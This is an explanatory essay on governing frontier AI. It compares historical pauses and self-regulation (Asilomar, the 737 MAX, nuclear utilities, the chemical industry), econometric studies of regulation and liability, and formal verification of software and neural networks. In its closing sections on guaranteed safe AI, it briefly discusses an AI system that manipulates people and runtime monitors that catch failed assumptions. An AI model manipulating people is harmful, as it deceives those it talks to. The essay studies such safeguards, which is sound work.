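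Boeing's failure differed from the one in the worked example at the start, where a firm correctly calculated that safety was not worth the money. The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*), and a second sensor would surely have cost less. Boeing misjudged the risk, and the people who could have corrected it had reasons to keep quiet. The prospect of paying for an accident does little to restrain a company that doesn't believe the accident will happen.

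Boeing could be careful when a problem was clear and pausing cost little. In May 2017, an engine maker warned that a supplier might have delivered defective turbine discs. Boeing stopped all 737 MAX flights, sent about 30 engines back to their maker for inspection and made its first delivery less than a week later.

### Conditions that frontier AI shares

| Case | Actors | Commercial prize for speed | Can others see a violation? | Does one actor's accident hurt the rest? | Outside enforcer |
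|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small research community | Small at first | Often, once work is published | Yes, through public reaction | NIH, from 1976 |
| Gain-of-function | A few specialised laboratories | Small | Federal projects yes, private ones rarely | Yes, through public reaction | The funding agencies |
| Nuclear utilities | A few dozen | Small, local monopolies | Yes, to peer inspectors | Yes, also financially | NRC and the insurer |
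| 737 MAX | Two main rivals | Very large | Hardly | Not much, a rival can gain | FAA, partly through Boeing's staff |
| Frontier AI | A few companies | Very large | Internal work, hardly | Depends on the accident | Weak |

Competition with a single major rival was enough to shape Boeing's whole 737 MAX programme, so agreement may be hard in frontier AI even though it has few actors. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts Asilomar with the 737 MAX and argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The nuclear case suggests a small correction, since the utilities were also businesses but had no competitors who would take their customers while they were being careful. AI companies do have such competitors, and in this respect they resemble Boeing much more than they resemble the biologists of 1974 or the utilities.

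Outsiders can't easily see what an AI company does with its internal models. INPO dealt with a similar problem at nuclear plants by sending in engineers from other plants, but AI companies would be reluctant to admit a rival's engineers, because what they saw could help the rival catch up. Embedded evaluators avoid this problem because they come from outside the industry. But Boeing's authorized representatives also had inside access, and it did not make them independent. It matters who pays an evaluator, who can dismiss one, and whether a worrying finding goes directly to someone with the power to act.

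Whether AI companies share one another's fate is harder to judge. Frontier models are built with similar methods, so a grave accident at one company would cast doubt on the others, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear plants. A large enough catastrophe would affect everyone. After a smaller failure, however, customers may move to a competitor, which leaves the other companies little reason to police the one that failed. The utilities also organised themselves only after an accident that frightened the whole country but killed nobody directly, and AI companies can't count on a warning that does so little harm.

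Frontier AI most obviously lacks an enforcer like the NRC or the NIH. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Legal power isn't enough on its own, as the FAA's record shows. Under a settlement that took effect in 2016, Boeing paid $12 million over a series of safety and quality violations and faced up to $24 million more if it failed to improve. It had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over the previous five years. The NIH had more leverage in the 1970s because scientists depended on its grants. AI companies raise their money privately, so a government would need other leverage, such as controlling chips or requiring a licence to release models.

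The pauses also differed in how they ended. Berg's group proposed a conference along with the halt, and that conference, held at Asilomar, produced rules under which work could resume. The end of the 2025 suspension depended on officials, who missed their deadline. Anyone designing a pause in AI development would benefit from settling in advance who decides when it ends and on what evidence. The Asilomar rules could rely on sealed rooms and weakened bacteria, which let researchers learn from experiments that were probably safe. It is still unclear whether laboratories can contain a frontier AI model as reliably.

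### Why chosen cases give no success rate

Two pauses and two attempts at self-policing can't show how often either approach works, because these well-known cases aren't a random sample. People remember Asilomar because scientists complied, and the 737 MAX because of its crashes. A call for a pause that everyone ignored would leave little record, and so would a fault that a company's internal inspectors found and fixed.

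Well-known cases can't show how often self-policing works unless we also know how likely successes and failures are to become famous. Suppose a historian knows of five successes and five failures. If every failure becomes famous but only one success in twenty does, the five known successes represent 100 actual successes, and self-policing works about 95 percent of the time. If every success becomes famous but only one failure in twenty does, it works about 5 percent of the time.

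Grace's list, which includes the recombinant DNA moratorium, contains only cases of restraint, so it can't show how common restraint is. Slow progress isn't always due to restraint, either. She notes that Alexander Fleming saw mould's effect on bacteria in 1928 and that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though no one was trying to hold penicillin back.

The lessons drawn from a case also depend on which years and companies it covers. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades while flying became much safer, so the 737 MAX alone doesn't prove that delegation fails. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, discussed earlier, counts civil aviation among the successes of risk control. The House committee's staff examined delegation only at Boeing, so their findings don't show how it worked at other manufacturers.

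The effects of the conditions in the table are hard to separate for a related reason. The nuclear utilities had peer inspection, shared liability, no competition for customers and a strong regulator, while Boeing had almost none of these, so any one of them might explain most of the difference. Separating their effects requires an industry with many firms and frequent accidents, such as chemicals, where researchers can compare companies that joined a self-regulation programme with those that did not.

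## Statistical studies of regulation, liability and self-regulation in other industries

Comparing firms under a rule with firms outside it shows the rule's effect only if the two groups are otherwise alike. Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, and regulators choose which products get lighter rules, so the two groups often differ from the start. Most disputes about such studies concern how well the researchers accounted for these differences.

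### Members and non-members in the chemical industry

The main trade association of American chemical makers created a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes how each company set its own targets and reported its own progress. The association could expel a member that fell short, but had never done so by the time of the study.

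King and Lenox used federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and checked whether members improved on that prediction faster than non-members. Members improved more slowly, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year when King and Lenox averaged the results by firm. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members.

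The companies that joined were larger, better known, and dirtier for their size and sector. Some may have joined because they were struggling to cut emissions, in which case they would have improved slowly anyway. King and Lenox tried to remove such differences by comparing each company with itself before and after joining. The gap was then no longer statistically significant, but this estimate relies on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Their results are fairly good evidence against a large benefit, but only weak evidence of harm.

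Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with the same problem by looking for plants that entered the programme because of events elsewhere in their company. For example, local pressure might force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Membership would then cost Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. Nothing else has changed in Louisiana, so a researcher can attribute a change in pollution there to the programme.

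In an unpublished version of *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), which used data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members of the self-regulation programme did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to comparable non-members. In several of the analyses, membership raised toxic air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent, enough to cancel about a year of the average decline across all plants. The published version covers 3,278 plants, and its results are also unfavourable to the programme.

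This method fails if Dow's work in New Jersey makes it cheaper to clean up its plants in Louisiana. But that would make the programme look better than it was, so it can't explain the bad result. The pollution measure is a bigger problem. Plants' output isn't public, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger divided pollution by the number of employees. If members' plants began producing more per worker, they would look dirtier on this measure even if each tonne of product caused no more pollution than before.

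### Why accidents gave a different answer

The same two economists also studied accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which used data on 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents. Their slides on the work, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, define these as work-related accidents with at least one death or three hospitalisations.

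Both results could be right. An explosion can kill a company's own workers, wreck its equipment and stop production, whereas emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Responsible Care worked largely by spreading advice, and a company has more reason to follow advice that saves it money. The public is also more likely to notice an explosion than a slow rise in emissions.

Part of the difference may instead come from reporting. King and Lenox raise the possibility that members reported their emissions more carefully than other companies and so appeared to pollute more. Reporting differences are less likely to affect counts of deaths, which a company can't easily leave out of its reports.

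The accident result has its own weaknesses. Serious accidents are rare, so a few more or fewer can change an estimate considerably. The study also assumes that government pressure over pollution affects whether a company joins the programme but has no direct effect on accidents at its plants. That assumption fails if companies respond to the pressure by storing fewer dangerous chemicals, because accidents would then fall even if the programme had no effect.

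If the difference is real, self-regulation works best where companies suffer much of the harm themselves. An AI company has good reason to follow advice on preventing theft of its models or sabotage of its systems, but less reason to follow advice on preventing harm to strangers when customers use its models.

A programme can also serve its members without making anyone safer. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that accidents at one chemical company did more damage to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. Outsiders may have had good reason to trust the other companies more. But King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by changing public perceptions without fixing the problem, and that would be expected to produce the same result.

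### What independent certification changed

According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Responsible Care had no independent certification before 2002 and made it mandatory for all participants in 2005. Under the old rules, a careless company could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and give itself a favourable report. Certification makes this harder because someone outside the company has to confirm the report.

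Both pollution studies cover years before this change, so they don't show how a certified programme performs. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore limit their conclusion to programmes without outside verification or enforceable penalties.

A certified company also has to do only what the code requires. The codes that King and Lenox examined required certain practices but set no emission levels. An auditor could confirm that a company had a plan to reduce waste without learning whether its waste had fallen. An auditor of an AI company's safety framework would have the same problem if the framework listed procedures but set no measurable level of risk.

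In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King argues that effective programmes need pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation, clear and impartial evaluation, and a forum where members can negotiate new rules. The nuclear utilities' programme had all of these, and King and Lenox cite the regulator behind it as one reason it may have worked better than Responsible Care.

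### What rules cost in lost innovation

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied French companies, which face much heavier labour regulation once they have 50 employees. A company with 49 employees that invents something useful may need to hire, and a single new employee would bring it under the extra rules. The share of companies that innovate falls sharply just below the threshold, and companies there also innovate less in response to growing demand. Aghion and colleagues used a model of the wider economy to estimate that the regulations reduce total innovation by 5.7 percent.

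The direct evidence comes from companies near the threshold, and the 5.7 percent estimate depends on a model that extends this evidence to other companies. An earlier version of the paper found that the loss was confined to incremental inventions, which makes sense because an invention that would take a company from 49 employees to 500 is worth having despite the extra obligations. The regulations concern employment, so the study is better evidence about size thresholds than about safety requirements. An AI law that exempted small developers might discourage companies just below its limit, but it would hardly discourage those at the frontier.

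The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires app developers to ask permission before they use customers' data for purposes such as targeted advertising. In another much-cited study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the disappearance of about a third of the available apps to the law, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Their model of the app market implies that the law lowers the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

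Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, objected that the study had no control group of similar apps that the law didn't cover. They think it probably overestimates the law's effect on exits, because other changes in the app store may explain the exits better. The number of exits is also a poor measure of what consumers lost, because abandoned apps can disappear without anyone missing them. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody knows which of the apps that were never released would have become popular.

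This problem is harder to solve when estimating how AI rules affect investment or entry. A rule for frontier models applies at once to nearly all of the few companies that build them, which leaves no similar companies for comparison. A company may also delay a model's release in one region without changing its total investment, so a study of that region alone would overstate the loss.

### Harms that product counts leave out

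Regulators write rules partly to keep some products off the market, but a count of lost apps does not distinguish those that secretly sold their users' data from useful ones. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* notes that the GDPR made European apps less intrusive. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge possible privacy benefits but do not include them in their estimate of lost innovation.

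In the worked example at the start, a researcher who counted only products and profits would record the 6 million that testing costs the firm and miss the 10 million gain to society.

Some studies count harms. *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (1989) used records of injuries and federal safety inspections at 6,842 American manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. It predicts that 10 percent more inspections with penalties would reduce workplace accidents by 2 percent. It also found that injury rates tend to return to normal within a few years, so if inspectors mostly visit plants after a bad year, some of the improvement would have happened anyway. A study like this also doesn't measure the effect of inspections on output or new products.

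### Medical devices under lighter approval

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, measured both innovation and safety. The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence before approval, which costs $75 million on average. For class II, a company usually has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, at an average cost of $24 million and a delay of ten months. For class I, it is generally enough to register the factory. (The averages come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies.)

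The FDA sometimes moves a type of device into a lower class. Rogers compared these types with similar ones whose class did not change at the time. For example, if serious injuries from a reclassified device fell from 10 to 6 a year while those from similar devices fell from 10 to 9, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 3 injuries a year. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the change. Rogers found no sign that their trends had differed beforehand.

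| Outcome | Class III to class II | Class II to class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per year | Up at least 140% | Up 62%, not significant in the preferred comparison |
| New firms entering | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Prices of procedures using the devices | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Hospitalisations | No clear change, possibly up | Down 61–71% |
| Deaths | No consistent change | Down 40–70%, less certain |

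The 600 percent increase is small in absolute terms, from about 0.1 to 0.7 new firms a year for each type of device. The price estimate depends on how Rogers matched devices to medical procedures. When human coders did the matching instead of a language model, the fall was only about 13 percent.

The most surprising result is that hospitalisations fell even though devices received less review. Rogers attributes this to liability. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave the makers of many class II devices a defence against lawsuits. When a device moved to class I, its maker no longer faced the review but lost that defence, and so was more exposed to lawsuits. Patents that mentioned safety became about twice as common.

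If this explanation is right, the drop to class I replaced one form of control with another. Rogers tested the explanation on a later deregulation, in 2015, of devices whose makers had already lost the legal defence. Safety did not detectably improve or worsen, which suggests that the review had added little safety for those devices.

In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution questions the accident data in an earlier version of the study. He points out that the FDA's incident database added reports from hospitals and other users in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996. Many of the moves to class I happened around the same time. The counts before and after those moves therefore come from different reporting systems, and similar trends in the sparse early data are weak evidence that the groups were comparable. Rogers replies that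 the law on reporting serious incidents is strictly enforced, and that changes in reporting would not explain why safety stayed the same in 2015. For 15 device types, Rogers could also divide the incidents by the number of procedures, and found a similar decline.

Fiedler's other objection matters more for frontier AI. The FDA moved devices out of class III when it thought they could safely receive less review, and these devices differed greatly from the ones that stayed. The study therefore can't show what would happen if the FDA relaxed its rules for a typical high-risk device.

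Rogers's own results suggest that the age of a technology matters too. Among devices moved from class III to class II, safety tended to worsen for types less than about 30 years old and to improve for older ones. For the move to class I, the dividing line was about 63 years. These figures are rough, and in a check based on the number of serious incidents, the effect of age was only marginally significant for the first move and not significant for the second. An age effect is still plausible, because once engineers know how a device fails, they can write standards against those failures, and a long review then finds fewer new problems. Frontier AI developers are still discovering how their models fail when they release them, so the study supports strict early review of AI more than it supports removing that review.

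### When liability chills innovation and when it redirects it

Rogers found that more liability made companies work harder on safety, but liability can also make them withdraw. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studies a sudden rise in the legal risk of American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. It compares innovation in implants before and after the rise with innovation in fields the rise did not affect. Innovation in implants fell substantially, but the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly.

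The supplier's position probably explains this. Suppose a chemical company earns $100,000 a year from selling plastic to implant makers and faces a 1 percent chance each year of a $100 million judgment, an expected loss of $1 million a year. It doesn't design the implants, so it can do little to make them safer, but it can stop selling to their makers and keep its other customers. The implant makers then lose a material they need. The manufacturers in Rogers's study, however, controlled the device's design and depended on income from it, so they had the means and a reason to make it safer.

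Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* combined records of lawsuits with the product launches of leading device companies. After lawsuits, both the defendants and other companies in the same category of device introduced fewer new products. The decline did not spread to other categories, and companies did not patent less, so they kept inventing but became more cautious about selling one kind of product. The main doubt is whether the lawsuits caused the decline, because they often follow the discovery of a defect, which can itself frighten customers and discourage launches. A count of launches also doesn't show whether the products that were never launched would have been dangerous.

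Lawmakers who want liability to steer innovation should therefore place it on companies that can change the design and that earn enough from the product to stay in the market. A frontier AI company is in this position for harms that come from how it trained or secured a model. For harms caused by another company's application, it may be more like the polymer supplier. If courts held it liable for uses it could not control, it might refuse to serve customers such as hospitals, even where its model would do a lot of good.

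### Companies that cannot pay

Liability works only on companies that have something to lose. A small company facing a claim larger than its assets can go bankrupt and leave part of the claim unpaid. Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof. In Rogers's data, serious incidents fell less at small companies after deregulation, and the share of claims against small companies that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply. The smallest companies, which liability controls least, also increased their patenting most under lighter approval rules backed by liability.

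A claim of a few billion dollars would hurt the largest AI companies but not ruin them, so liability for ordinary harms should affect them much as it affects large device makers. But they would be judgment-proof in a catastrophe. If a company has assets of $500 billion and an accident does $10 trillion of damage, the company can pay at most 5 percent, so it undervalues safeguards just as the firm with assets of 30 million did in the worked example. If an accident killed most people, there might be no courts left to hear a claim.

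Rogers suggests compulsory insurance as a remedy for small firms. An insurer that will have to pay for accidents has reason to charge careless companies more and to insist on precautions. Insurance can raise the limit on compensation from what one company owns to what an insurer can pay, but damage of $10 trillion would bankrupt insurers too. To make companies take enough care to prevent harms on that scale, a government has to act before the accident, through approval rules, limits on development or inspections.

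### From frequent harms to a catastrophe

Statistics can't show directly whether such measures work either. Suppose a rule halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe at each of five AI companies, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is about 78 percent with the rule and 61 percent without it. Ten years without a catastrophe is the most likely result in both cases, so it would be only weak evidence that the rule works. Yet the rule would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe by about 17 percentage points, which would justify a very high cost.

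Smaller, more frequent incidents can be a misleading substitute for rare disasters. King and Lenox used a similar substitute, toxic emissions, partly because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a single company. But the later studies of Responsible Care found that accidents fell while pollution did not improve. A researcher with only the emissions data would have concluded that the programme did nothing for safety. With AI, researchers could easily make the opposite error and overestimate progress on safety, if companies became good at preventing the everyday failures that annoy customers but made no progress on the rare ones that could kill large numbers of people.

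## What formal verification has proved and what it cost

Formal verification can give evidence that a system is safe before any accident happens. Engineers write down exactly what the system must do and prove mathematically that it does, and a computer checks the proof. The proof covers every situation in its model, including ones that have never happened, while testers can try only some of the situations a system might meet. People have proved useful properties of small, critical programs and of some neural networks, and some researchers want to extend the method to the most capable AI.

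### How a proof of safety works

Formal verification needs a model of the system, a specification, a proof and a checker. For example, a program might handle withdrawals from a bank account. In the model, the account starts with a balance *b* of at least 0. When a customer asks for an amount *a*, the program subtracts it from the balance if *a* ≤ *b* and otherwise does nothing. The specification is that the balance never falls below 0.

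If *a* ≤ *b*, the new balance *b* − *a* is at least 0. Otherwise the balance doesn't change. So a withdrawal can't make a nonnegative balance negative, and since the balance starts at 0 or more, it stays at 0 or more after any number of withdrawals. The checker, usually a fairly small program, confirms that each step of this argument follows from the rules of logic.

People don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because the checker rejects faulty proofs, but they still have to trust the checker, the model and the specification. If a customer of this bank asks to withdraw −100, the program adds 100 to the balance. The proof is still correct, because the specification doesn't forbid this. The model also assumes that withdrawals happen one at a time. If the real program handles two at once, it may check both against the same balance and overdraw the account.

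### The record in ordinary software

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what other programs can do. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C, leaving out the assembly and the code that starts the machine. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line verified.

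The project took about 25 person-years. About twelve went into verifying the kernel itself, and most of the rest went into tools and proof libraries.

seL4 was expensive compared with ordinary software, but not compared with software made very reliable by older methods. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from within the seL4 project, cites an estimate of about $1,000 a line from Green Hills, which made its own high-assurance kernel. The post estimates that seL4 cost two to three times as much as low-assurance software. Another document from Trustworthy Systems gives $200 to $400 a line for critical verified systems. At that price, a million lines would cost $200 million to $400 million, even if proofs got no harder as programs grew.

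Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan of a British research programme, that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. She also describes the main success of verified software under attack. In HACMS, an American military research programme, components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

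Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, allow a more direct comparison between verified and ordinary software. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) describes Csmith, a tool that tests compilers by generating random programs. Over three years, its developers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others into wrong code.

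One of those compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that its translation is correct. Csmith found bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, but CompCert had none of the middle-stage bugs that Csmith found in every other compiler. According to a passage quoted by the seL4 project, as of early 2011 a newer version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, despite about six years of processor time spent looking.

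*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several computers have to agree on shared data. It reported 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Faria (2017) pointed out on a mailing list for safety engineers that all of them lay where verified code met something else. They were in the specification, in supporting tools, or in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the machine and network around it. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none.

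A proof might assume, for example, that every message arrives complete. If unverified code cuts long messages short, the verified program will correctly process the wrong data. The proofs seem to have eliminated the faults they covered, so anyone assessing a verified system should concentrate on its assumptions. This doesn't settle whether the effort is worthwhile, and Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) note in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* that there is still considerable disagreement about how practical formal verification is.

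Verified software can also be a small part of a larger system. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) gives the example of the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50 to 40 percent.

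### Bounds for a small neural network

A neural network is easy to model because it is a long formula whose numbers (its parameters) are all known. But training sets those numbers, so there is no programmer's reasoning for a proof to follow. The verifier has to work out what the formula can produce over a whole range of inputs.

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. It has two units, which replace negative numbers with 0:

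*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁ + 0.5)

output = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest possible values at each step. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so *h*₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. In the same way, *h*₂ lies between 0 and 0.4. Adding these ranges gives an output between 0.1 and 0.9.

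In fact the output is always 0.5. Neither unit ever receives a negative number, so the output is *x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₂ − *x*₁ + 0.5, and the inputs cancel. Interval bounds do not capture this because they treat the units as independent. When *h*₁ reaches its highest value of 0.5, *h*₂ is 0, not 0.4. The network would meet a specification that requires an output of at most 0.6, but interval bounds cannot prove that.

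The verifier can split each input's range into smaller ranges and check each combination separately. For this network, the upper bound is 0.5 plus the widths of the two input ranges. Cutting both ranges into quarters gives 16 combinations, each with an upper bound of 0.6, which proves the claim. With ten inputs, the same cut would give about a million combinations, and a small colour picture has 3,072 inputs.

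A better method keeps the formulas instead of only their lowest and highest values, so *x*₁ and *x*₂ can cancel, which here gives exactly 0.5. This is harder when a unit's input can be either negative or positive, because the unit follows a different formula in each case. The verifier can approximate such a unit, which loosens the bound, or examine both cases. Twenty such units can produce about a million combinations of cases. The best current tools approximate first, then split the problem where the bounds are too loose.

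### What the latest competition verified

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools handled networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The tasks included these:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | The drone stays stable within a region |
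| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Every state counted as safe is within limits and leads only to safe states |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to a picture do not change its label |
| Predictor of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | The prediction stays in an expected range, for example when sensor readings change slightly |
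| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Changes to one or more pixels do not change the label |

The benchmark with the largest network, VGGNet-16, dates from 2022. A network's size is also a poor guide to how much a tool has proved, because some of the VGGNet-16 tasks change only a single pixel. The transformers in the table are more relevant to frontier AI, since large language models use the same basic design. But large language models commonly have hundreds of billions of parameters, while the researchers who proposed this benchmark deliberately shrank its transformers to make verification feasible. The shrunken networks label only about 60 percent of pictures correctly.

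The winning tool settled 3,164 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did this once, and an unfinished new tool did it 955 times. Verifiers can have bugs too, so the organisers eventually want to require each tool to produce a proof that others can check.

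Networks that are easier to verify can be less accurate. One benchmark used image classifiers trained to resist small changes in colour values, which run from 0 to 255. A classifier trained to resist changes of up to 2 steps labelled 84 percent of pictures correctly, and the verifier certified 66 percent as correct and safe from such changes. For a classifier trained to resist changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57 and 35 percent.

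A wider version of the first classifier labelled 85 percent of the pictures correctly, but the verifier certified only 60 percent. Even with up to 1,000 seconds per picture, the verifier ran out of time on 14 percent of them, compared with 7 percent for the narrower network. The true share of correct and safe answers is therefore between 60 and 75 percent for the wider network and between 66 and 73 percent for the narrower one, so the results don't show which network is more robust.

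All of these properties are mathematical statements about a network's inputs and outputs. Nobody has a comparable formula for "does not help anyone build a weapon", so even a verifier that could handle the largest language model could not check that property.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a much wider use of proofs in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that people can control advanced AI only by building systems that provably meet human requirements. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. A powerful AI system could design such machines, and people would not need to trust it because it would have to supply a proof with each design.

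Tegmark also wants to replace parts of neural networks with ordinary programs. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he described a tool that examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same. His group then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training examples. He called this a toy example. If the method worked for larger networks, it would avoid the need to verify them directly, but addition is much easier to specify than most of what a language model does. He also proposed a law against building AGI without quantitative safety bounds, which he compared to the rules for selling medicines.

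*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework with three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which provides evidence that the system meets the specification in that model. The framework has the same structure as the proof for the bank account, except that its model includes part of the outside world.

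### Modelling the world

Dickson's main objection is that mathematicians prove things about symbols, and nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world. He points out that self-driving cars carry no guarantee against crashing, although companies have invested heavily in them and a guarantee would be very valuable. He thinks engineers would have to simulate a new virus's effects on a human body over years to prove that it is harmless. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes.

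Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a proof does not require an exact simulation. For example, physicists do not need to calculate a swinging weight's whole path to prove that it will never rise above a certain height, because its energy is limited. Engineers can also design new systems with verification in mind, which is easier than verifying existing ones.

The world model can also be deliberately cautious, including everything that could really happen and some things that could not. This is called a sound over-approximation. The interval from 0.1 to 0.9 in the network example was one, and it was correct but too loose to prove the claim. A world model can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose a self-driving car's model lets a pedestrian step in any direction at up to 3 metres a second. If the car needs two seconds to stop, a pedestrian within 6 metres of its path could get in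 front of it in that time. A car that always left enough room would be safe in this model without predicting pedestrians' intentions, but it would hardly move on a busy street.

Human behaviour is a harder case when the danger is an AI system that manipulates people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the framework, answers Dickson and other critics. One commenter on that response asked how anyone could soundly over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. If the model allows any message to persuade anyone of anything, the only provably safe system is one that sends no messages. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for AI that talks to people and weakest for machines whose physical behaviour engineers already understand.

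Dickson describes the aim as a failure rate of zero, but the framework also allows a bound on the probability of harm. A bound is more realistic, although it still depends on the model. Suppose engineers prove that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million in their model, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model omits something important. The true risk could then be as high as about 1 percent, ten thousand times the proven figure. Beyond some point, tightening the proof adds very little safety compared with improving the model.

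### Specifying harm

A world model is of little use without a definition of the outcomes to prevent. Dickson observes that a DNA sequence can be harmful in many ways, for instance as the genome of a virus or an insertion into human cells. He doubts that a usable definition of misinformation exists, since even a real photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

A reader of Dickson's essay fairly objected that he had replaced the actual proposals with more ambitious ones. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted a synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens, not a proof that every possible sequence is harmless. A manufacturer could specify that a machine must refuse every sequence on a list, and engineers could verify the software that checks orders against it. But the list would not include a pathogen newly designed by an AI system, which is one of the dangers that worries people most.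 The narrower specification is still useful because it makes known attacks harder, but other safeguards would have to address unknown ones.

Another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the gap in biology is even wider. He says scientists do not yet know what much of human DNA and RNA does, so the proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a replacement for generally capable AI, because he thinks the safety tax would make developers who limited themselves to it uncompetitive.

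### Physical inputs and physical machines

Even a perfect model needs data about the situation it is supposed to predict. Dickson's example is the human brain. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of one, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). A whole brain at that level of detail would need a million times as much, and the map wouldn't reveal how the person will react to a message tomorrow.

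Cautious models reduce this problem, because a proof may need only a range for each quantity. A power grid controller, for example, can rely on demand staying between two limits without data on each household. Ammann's plan also calls for monitors that compare incoming measurements with the model while the system runs. If conditions fall outside the model, a simpler backup controller can take over from the main one.

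A commenter on the response to critics thought monitoring was an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That seems too harsh, because the guarantee holds only while the model's assumptions do, and a monitor can detect when some of them fail. Monitoring works much better for a power grid, where engineers can switch to a backup in time, than for an irreversible harm that nobody notices until later.

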